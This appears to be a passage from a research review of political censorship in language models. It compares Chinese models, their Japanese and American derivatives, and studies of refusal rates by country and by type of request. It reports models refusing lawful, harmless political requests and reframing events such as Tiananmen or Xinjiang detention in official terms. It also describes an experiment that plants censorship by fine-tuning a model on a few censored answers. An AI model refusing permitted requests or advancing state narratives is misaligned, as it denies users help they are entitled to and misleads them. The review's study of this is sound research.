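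The corpora seem to overlap a good deal, at least in their languages, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they contain the same accounts of Chinese politics. Derivative models avoid this problem because the second developer starts from the first developer's weights.

### Chinese models retrained in Japan

Japanese companies often build on Qwen because it is good at Japanese and its licence allows commercial use. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 openly released Japanese derivatives of Chinese models that six companies made between December 2023 and July 2025. They tested four, all based on Qwen, from three companies they did not name.

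The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers meet the national safety requirements. Ito and Takaguchi used the 300 questions about overthrowing the government, damaging China's security or image, and splitting the country. Examples include how to balance international law and national interests in the South China Sea, and how to use false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence. They asked the questions in simplified Chinese and counted answers with phrases such as "I cannot answer" as refusals and answers with phrases such as "As an AI language model" as "reservations".

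| Models | Share of answers with a refusal or reservation |
| --- | --- |
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

These rates alone are poor evidence of Chinese influence. Llama 2 13B, an American model, reached 21.3%, nearly twice the rate of derivative C. Many of the questions are requests for help with deception, which most safety-trained models would decline regardless of developer. The derivatives also gave answers that a Japanese company would have had little reason to teach its model, and these are better evidence. Derivative C wrote that separatist activities violate the Chinese constitution and that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. Derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive".

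Two of the four models therefore kept Chinese official positions after Japanese retraining. Ito and Takaguchi read the other two models' answers themselves and confirmed that much of the political character had gone. It is unclear how much retraining changed any of the four, because the original Qwen models ranged from 29.7% to 67.0%. If derivative D came from Qwen 2.5 32B (44.7%), retraining lowered the figure only a little, but if it came from the 14B version (62.7%), retraining lowered it by nearly half.

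#### Which release the companies started from

A company that starts from Qwen's base model inherits what Qwen learned in pretraining. If it starts from the instruction-tuned release, it also inherits Alibaba's fine-tuning and safety training, unless its own training overwrites them. A Chinese official position in the Japanese model could then come from either Qwen's pretraining or Alibaba's post-training, so the comparison could not separate their effects. Starting from the base model avoids this problem only if that model had no assistant training, which is uncertain for some Qwen releases.

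Ito and Takaguchi list a starting model for each derivative, but the models' names don't reliably show whether they are base or instruction-tuned versions. For example, they list "Qwen-14B" as a starting model, but the "Qwen 14B" they tested began its answers with "As an AI assistant", which suggests it was instruction-tuned.

| Company | Derivatives | Listed starting models | Had the starting model been post-trained? |
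| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rinna | 6 | Qwen 7B and 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B, and in one case also DeepSeek R1 | Unclear |
| Axcxept | 5 | Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B, a small DeepSeek R1 model | Yes for the DeepSeek-based model, otherwise unclear |
| Lightblue | 3 | Qwen 14B, Qwen 1.5 72B, a small DeepSeek R1 model | Yes for the DeepSeek-based model, otherwise unclear |
| AKA Virtual | 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B | Unclear |
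| Karakuri | 2 | Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | Unclear |
| ABEJA | 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Yes |

The names also give some hints. For instance, rinna released a plain 32B model alongside "instruct" versions of it, which would make sense if the plain model had started from a base model.

All four tested models had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone cannot explain why two kept the official positions and two lost them. The starting release could explain the difference if C and D started from instruction-tuned models and A and B from base models. The companies' later fine-tuning, which they rarely disclose, could also be responsible. Ito and Takaguchi say they do not know what removed the political content.

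Some of the derivatives on the list are registered as "domestic base models" in a project backed by the Japanese government, so a model labeled Japanese wasn't necessarily trained in Japan from the start.

### DeepSeek's Llama and Qwen students

In the reverse case, a Chinese company, DeepSeek, trained an American model. It used about 800,000 samples from R1 to train six smaller models, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. Both kinds should show R1's political refusals if training on the samples passed them on, but only the Qwen models should if the refusals depended on a Chinese starting model.

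In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested this with 10,030 English questions on subjects such as Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xi Jinping. They kept only questions that R1 censored and that none of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or OpenAI's o3-mini flagged as harmful. The harm filter was necessary because o3-mini also declined 83% of an existing set of China-related prompts, mostly for being harmful in other ways.

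R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of cases it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. Naseh and colleagues count both refusals and these stock answers as censorship.

| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen students (four sizes) | 0.26–0.30% |
| Llama student, 8B | 0.25% |
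| Llama student, 70B | 0.15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |

R1's own rate is 100% because the questions were selected from those it censored, but this selection does not explain the contrast with the students. When the researchers wrote 2,880 new questions on the same subjects, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 of the 96 categories. By this test, hardly any of R1's censorship passed to the students, and the starting model made almost no difference. Ko cites the study as showing that R1's censorship transfers to distilled models, a much stronger claim than these numbers support.

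The most likely reason is that DeepSeek's samples contained very few political questions. To test whether R1's censorship can transfer, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, the new model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and with thirty, to 95.5%. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, and the censorship spread to other sensitive subjects.

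This suggests that a company could teach a model an official position with very little data. But the thirty examples were about 3% of that small dataset, and 3% of DeepSeek's dataset would be more than 20,000 examples. The researchers also used only a Qwen model that Alibaba had already post-trained, so a Llama model might need more examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest that other values may transfer between models more easily than refusals do.

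Rager and colleagues reached a different result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. They built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss, counting a subject as refused if the model declines at least half of a handful of requests about it. Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek started from, would discuss the Chinese political system, human rights, Taiwan and Tibet. DeepSeek's version refused all of these subjects and every other category of China-sensitive subjects that the researchers list.

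A search for refusals will find more of them than a fixed set of questions will. Still, refusals across so many subjects are hard to reconcile with a censorship rate of 0.15%, or about 15 answers in 10,030. The wording, prompt language or model settings may have differed enough to affect the results. Running both sets of questions on the same copy of the model would be a simple way to check.

If Rager and colleagues are right, their finding is some of the clearest evidence that later training can create political refusals. The models before and after DeepSeek's training share American pretraining, so a shortage of Chinese text about dissidents cannot explain the change.

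### An American company retrains DeepSeek's models

In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions R1 censors. Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,030 questions and found no censored answers.

They also checked the accuracy of R1 1776 by comparing its answers to 600 of the questions with those they obtained from the original R1 after overcoming its censorship. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of the comparisons and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and had co-authored the Charter 08 manifesto. According to GPT-4.1, he was not a student leader and only signed the charter.

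The judges were language models, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't show that either is accurate. But the comparison suggests that R1 had learned a good deal about these subjects and that post-training taught it not to share that information. This is evidence against missing training text as the cause of R1's refusals, though missing text may still explain errors in other Chinese models. The mistakes about Qin suggest that Perplexity's retraining could have added inaccuracies.

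Perplexity also retrained DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student, and Rager and colleagues found that some of the censorship had survived in it. They tested the model at full precision and in an 8-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of China-sensitive subjects, none of which the full-precision version refused. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version apologised and declined, while the full-precision version described the protests.

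A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision version but served customers the 8-bit one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Rounding the weights adds no political information, so the retrained model must still have had a tendency to refuse, which small changes to the weights could bring out again. Llama 3.3 70B had answered questions on these subjects before DeepSeek trained it, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training.

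The same could be true of the Japanese derivatives. A model that answers freely in one test may still have a weakened version of the first developer's training. But a downloaded model does not include the filter that the original provider applies on its own service. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ 32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of their questions, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website.

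These studies of retraining measured refusals and official positions on Chinese subjects. None tested whether a retrained model takes China's side against Canada in a border dispute, or whether its views on divorce change. Testing the Llama student on Bladon and Bent's stories before and after DeepSeek's training would show whether a Chinese company can move an American model towards China.

### What each design holds fixed

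| Comparison | Example | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished models from two countries | Pan and Xu | The questions | Corpus, post-training, filters, company and law |
| Language ability of models from two countries | Wang and colleagues | The test texts and the approximate model size | Corpus, post-training and company |
| Matched pair | Bladon and Bent | The developer and its base model | Post-training, and how well the test works on each version |
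| Continued pretraining | Waight and colleagues | The starting model and the later instruction training | The added documents |
| Change of prompt language | Ko | The model | The language, the translation and any filter specific to a language |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | Ito and Takaguchi | The model family, but not the exact release | The Japanese text and each company's later training |
| Qwen and Llama students of R1 | Naseh and colleagues | The teacher and its samples | The starting model and its size |
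| Llama before and after DeepSeek's training | Rager and colleagues | The starting model | DeepSeek's training |
| R1 before and after Perplexity's training | Naseh and colleagues | The starting model | Perplexity's training |
| One base model that companies in two countries post-train | Tulu 3 8B and DeepSeek's 8B student, untested on politics | The base model | Post-training, including its purpose and method, company and law |

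## Whether legal compulsion can be told from a developer's choice

DeepSeek's training probably created the political refusals that Rager and colleagues found in its version of Llama, but that doesn't explain why DeepSeek trained the model this way. The company may have been obeying Chinese law. It may also have gone further than the law requires to stay out of trouble, given its customers what it thought they wanted, or acted on its own political views. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so researchers have to infer the reasons from how the models behave.

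### What each motive would predict

| Motive | Subjects the company restricts | Where the restriction applies | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeying the law | Those that the rules or official tests cover | Services that the rules cover | New rules |
| Anticipating the law | A wider set, including harmless requests that look risky | Possibly every version, if separate versions cost too much | Stricter or looser enforcement |
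| Serving a market | Those that its customers want it to avoid | Products for those customers | Different customers |
| Acting on its own view | Those on which the company has a view | Every market | Different managers or staff |

These predictions overlap a good deal. A company could apply a restriction abroad as well because it agrees with it, or because it fears its regulator and maintains only one model. The restriction may also be an unintended side effect of the training data.

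Unusual requests make it easier to tell the motives apart. A company that restricts politics out of loyalty to the government has little reason to refuse to help with a pro-government rally, but one that worries about its regulator might refuse because any political crowd is a risk.

### The same request in different countries

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu and colleagues tested requests of this kind on ten instruction-tuned models. Four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two were small models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

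In each request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with a lawful, nonviolent political activity. The 216 political requests cover 18 policies, such as a minimum wage or rules on online speech, and vary in three ways:

- The activity takes place in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place.
- The user wants to organise other people (for instance in a petition, strike or peaceful protest) or to research and write something alone.
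- The user supports the government's policy or opposes it.

One user, for example, wants to write a newspaper opinion piece supporting the government's rules on where people may protest. The three versions of this request differ only in the government and the cities, which are Zhengzhou and Qingdao, Lisbon and Porto, or the invented Ashland and Westbrook. If a model refuses only the Chinese version, general caution cannot be the reason.

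The table gives refusal rates for English requests, in per cent.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Organising others | Acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Two language models coded the answers, but the gap was similar in a sample of 480 answers that people coded (77.3% versus 21.6%).

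Asking for help organising others also raised the Chinese models' refusal rate more than opposing the government did, by 27 points on average compared with 15. The models refused 23.6% of requests to help one person support the government and 41.7% of requests to help one person criticise it. They refused 53.7% of requests to help organise support for the government and 65.7% of requests to help organise opposition. So they refused to help organise support for a government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it.

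The averages hide large differences between the four companies.

| Model | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign democracy | Effect of organising others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

All four refused far more often when the request concerned China, but DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change when the request concerned organising. A law that applies to every company cannot by itself explain this difference, or the gap between Qwen and Yi in country favourability.

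It is also uncertain whether the models were reacting to *political* organising in particular. To check this, Liu and colleagues included 12 requests about harmless community activities, such as a charity book drive. Organising raised the Chinese models' refusal rate for these requests by 8 percentage points, which is only two answers out of 24. The effect was about 19 points larger for political requests. This difference was statistically significant when topics were treated as the sample (p = 0.037), but not in a test that accounted for there being only four models (p = 0.26).

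### Why this resembles censorship

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people act together. One explanation is that criticism helps the government find corrupt officials and failed policies, whereas collective action is more dangerous because people are more willing to protest when they expect others to join. On this view, even a pro-government rally is a risk because it shows people that they can organise.

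The Chinese models' refusals follow a similar order. They refuse to help with organising more than with criticism, whichever side the user takes. This counts against loyalty as the main motive. The pattern also doesn't look like narrow obedience to the rules, which do not forbid a lawful petition in support of a minimum wage.

The models are stricter than the censors in one respect, since they refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could apparently distinguish this criticism from organising, because when Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese only to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95% of it as not mobilising anyone. Doubao often refused even to classify the requests, declining 61 of 72 times when they involved political organising in China.

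A company that anticipates the law would probably make its model refuse this broadly, because an answer that angers the regulator could harm the company far more than an unnecessary refusal. But the broad refusals could also come from general safety training that spread to political subjects, or from the training text. Liu and colleagues conclude that they cannot distinguish between these three explanations with their data.

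For a similar reason, they do not claim that regulation has a causal effect. Their experiment changed the request and left the law the same, so it shows that the models treat China differently but not why. Measuring the law's effect would require a comparison with similar companies that the law does not bind, or with the same companies before it applied.

Their one direct comparison of the two countries was inconclusive. It matched 58 harmful political requests, such as for help rigging an election, with 58 harmful requests of other kinds. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger on the political requests, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. The Chinese models also refused all the non-political requests, which is the highest possible score, so the test might have missed a general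 difference in caution.

The results in Chinese are harder to reconcile with the legal explanation. Chinese rules mainly concern services for the mainland public, who mostly write in Chinese, so restrictions should be at least as strong in that language. The effect of organising was about as large in Chinese as in English, but the gap between China and foreign democracies was only 18 points, compared with 62 in English.

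Evasion accounts for some of the difference. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers gave heavily qualified or partial help, compared with 2% in English. Counting those answers as refusals widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, which is still only about half the English gap. The coding of the Chinese answers is also preliminary. A Chinese company has a reason to prefer evasion to refusal, because the national safety standard also limits refusals.

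### American models and repressive governments

American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies. Chinese content rules do not bind a company that offers no service in mainland China, so a model can refuse requests about China without its developer being legally required to make it do so.

The pattern differed from that of the Chinese models. The American models refused about two thirds of the requests to organise against the Chinese government, just under a quarter of those to organise in its support, and almost none of the rest (calculated from the published rates). The reason may have been the user's safety, since organising against the government is much riskier in China than in Portugal.

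A study by Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, found something similar for other governments. According to the Associated Press story *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), the Board sent ten commercial models seven kinds of request in English, as a user in Australia. These included writing a critical pamphlet or a limerick and giving reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and Taiwan than in countries that punish such criticism, including Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

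The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, in *Do amerických AI modelů proniká čínská cenzura*, reports further details from the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote leaflets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against Xi Jinping and the king of Thailand, citing safety. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused requests for leaflets against the two Asian leaders but never refused requests for leaflets against Trump or Charles.

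Thai law does not stop someone in Brisbane from criticising Thailand's king. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, suggested that the models have a safety feature meant for users in countries where such criticism can lead to prison, and that the companies had paid too little attention to inconsistent answers. The Board could not determine the cause, but it also mentioned biases in the training data and companies' assessments of their own risks and liabilities as possible causes. A foreign speech law could therefore affect an American model without anyone enforcing it.

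All the foreign places in Liu and colleagues' study were in democracies, so the study cannot show whether the Chinese models refused because China is their own country or because political organising is dangerous there. Adding Thai and Saudi cities would help to separate these explanations. If Chinese models refused requests about Bangkok as often as those about Beijing, Chinese law would be an unlikely explanation.

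#### A study that reports no effect of country

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the distribution of refusals does not differ across countries. They tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that governments or the platform had removed. For the other half, a language model took prompts on subjects sensitive in China and rewrote them for China, the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel.

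But the same paper reports that models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and those about the United States and France least often, and that the differences between countries were statistically significant. The conclusion seems to rest instead on the observation that a model that often refuses prompts about one country tends to do the same for the others. That can be true even if every model refuses prompts about China more often than prompts about other countries.

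The rewriting also makes this a weaker test of the effect of country than the one by Liu and colleagues, since a prompt about a French protest may differ from its Chinese counterpart in more than location. The study is better evidence that companies differ for reasons unrelated to nationality. Llama 3.1 8B, an American model, refused 63% of the prompts, compared with 39% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 37% for GPT-4o.

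Yadav and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B and the model that DeepSeek made from it. Llama refused 32% of the full prompts and DeepSeek's version 26%. When the researchers asked only whether the model could answer questions about the same topics, Llama refused 0.9% and DeepSeek's version 11.8%. DeepSeek's training seems to have made the model somewhat less likely to refuse explicit requests but more likely to refuse when asked only about the topic.

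### Filters and restrictions in the weights

The location of a restriction is another clue to the developer's motive. A serving filter affects only the provider's own service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model, including copies used in countries where Chinese law does not apply. A company that restricted only its mainland service would probably be responding to mainland law or customers rather than its own convictions.

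A restriction in the weights is weaker evidence of the company's motive. The company may believe in the restriction, or it may have added it only to pass the national standard's test of unfiltered output, then released the same weights abroad to avoid paying for a second version.

In early 2024, Yu compared several developers' models on Hugging Face, where the companies' filters do not apply, with the versions on Chinese platforms (*Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*). On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen said that people have a right to mock political leaders, but on Alibaba's platform it said that this depends on the political system. DeepSeek favoured the party's positions in both places. This suggests that some of Alibaba's restrictions applied only to its platform, while DeepSeek's were in the model itself.

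But the comparison was small and informal, and the two versions of a model may have differed in more than their filters. Qwen sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question in the same language. When Yu asked for an imaginary speech by Trump about China, Qwen refused on Hugging Face but wrote it on the Chinese platform, the reverse of what a filter would produce.

#### An audit of DeepSeek's service

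In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's official API in February and March 2025. They asked it in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed.

The service blocked only 12 topics outright. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply. The error messages almost certainly came from a filter, and the blank replies probably did too.

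Omissions were more common. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues could compare the two. In 72 cases, about 11%, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires. The omissions were most common for legal institutions, politics and historical events, and many of the affected prompts criticised the government or called for collective action.

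An answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords, so 72 is only a rough count, but some of these answers had nothing to do with the question. R1 may have learned to change the subject after its reasoning, or other software may have replaced the answer. Qiu and colleagues could not tell which, because they saw only what the service returned. Testing the same topics on a downloaded copy of R1 would help, since any remaining omissions would have to come from the weights.

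The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers contained words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" less often than V3's replies did. They interpret this as suppression, but the evidence is weak because R1's reasoning describes how to write a good answer, and V3 may have repeated words like "objective" from that description.

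Liu and colleagues' experiment also mixes the two kinds of restriction, because it counts a block by the provider's filter as a refusal. The two open-weight models they tested still refused more requests about China than about foreign democracies, so the weights probably account for some of the effect. But one of those models was Meta's Llama, and the average does not show how much of the difference came from Qwen.

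A Chinese company can also release a model that openly criticises the government. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights. It answered that China does, and that the United Nations and others had documented the violations extensively. This shows that Chinese law has not led every Chinese company to build the official position into every model. It doesn't show that Zhipu ignores the law, because the company's service for the mainland public might answer differently.

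### From refusal to reframing

A company can also satisfy a regulator by having its model give the official account of a subject. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They gave the models 200 pictures on sensitive subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 1989 protests, and asked in Chinese and English what each one showed. Other prompts named the subject without a picture.

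Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 21,708 answers was a refusal, and separately whether it advanced the government's account. One model described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade, and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

| Qwen generation | Answers that advance the official account | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 4.8% | 9.0% |
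| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33.0% | 4.6% |

All nine models have open weights, so a provider's filter is an unlikely source of the official accounts.

The increase has a p-value of 0.083, the lowest possible with four generations. Four numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, and a two-sided test counts both a perfect rise and a perfect fall, so the minimum is 2/24.

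A bigger problem is that the four models differ in more than their political training. The newer ones are slightly larger, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture. The newer models' typical answers are also about four times as long as the oldest model's. A longer answer has more room for an official phrase, which the judge counts even if the rest of the answer is accurate.

Newer models may also recognise more of the pictures. Across all nine models, 36.5% of answers advanced the official account when the prompt named the subject, but only 9.8% did when the prompt showed a picture of it. A model can't reframe a subject it doesn't recognise, so better recognition could raise the share of such answers even if Alibaba's political training had not changed.

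Yang and colleagues make no causal claim about regulation, but they argue that governance helps explain the difference between Chinese and other models because the difference was largest on the most sensitive pictures. On those pictures, 18.4% of the Chinese models' answers advanced the official account, compared with 5.9% of the other models' answers. On the less sensitive pictures, the figures were 3.5% and 0.4%. But, as with Pan and Xu's less-sensitive questions, a censored training corpus could produce the same pattern. The size of the difference also depended on which model judged the answers. Chinese models advanced the official account 3.2 times as often as the others when Claude was the judge, but 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.5 was.

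The change in Qwen's answers is consistent with a company having to meet the national standard's limits on both refusals and banned content. The timing supports this explanation only modestly, because the largest increase came between the January and September 2025 releases, before the standard took effect that November. But the technical document the standard builds on was already public.

Market pressure could explain the fall in refusals just as well, because most customers dislike a model that declines to answer. It is a weaker explanation for the official wording, at least in models that developers around the world download. Researchers who counted only refusals in a before-and-after study would have concluded that Qwen had become more open.
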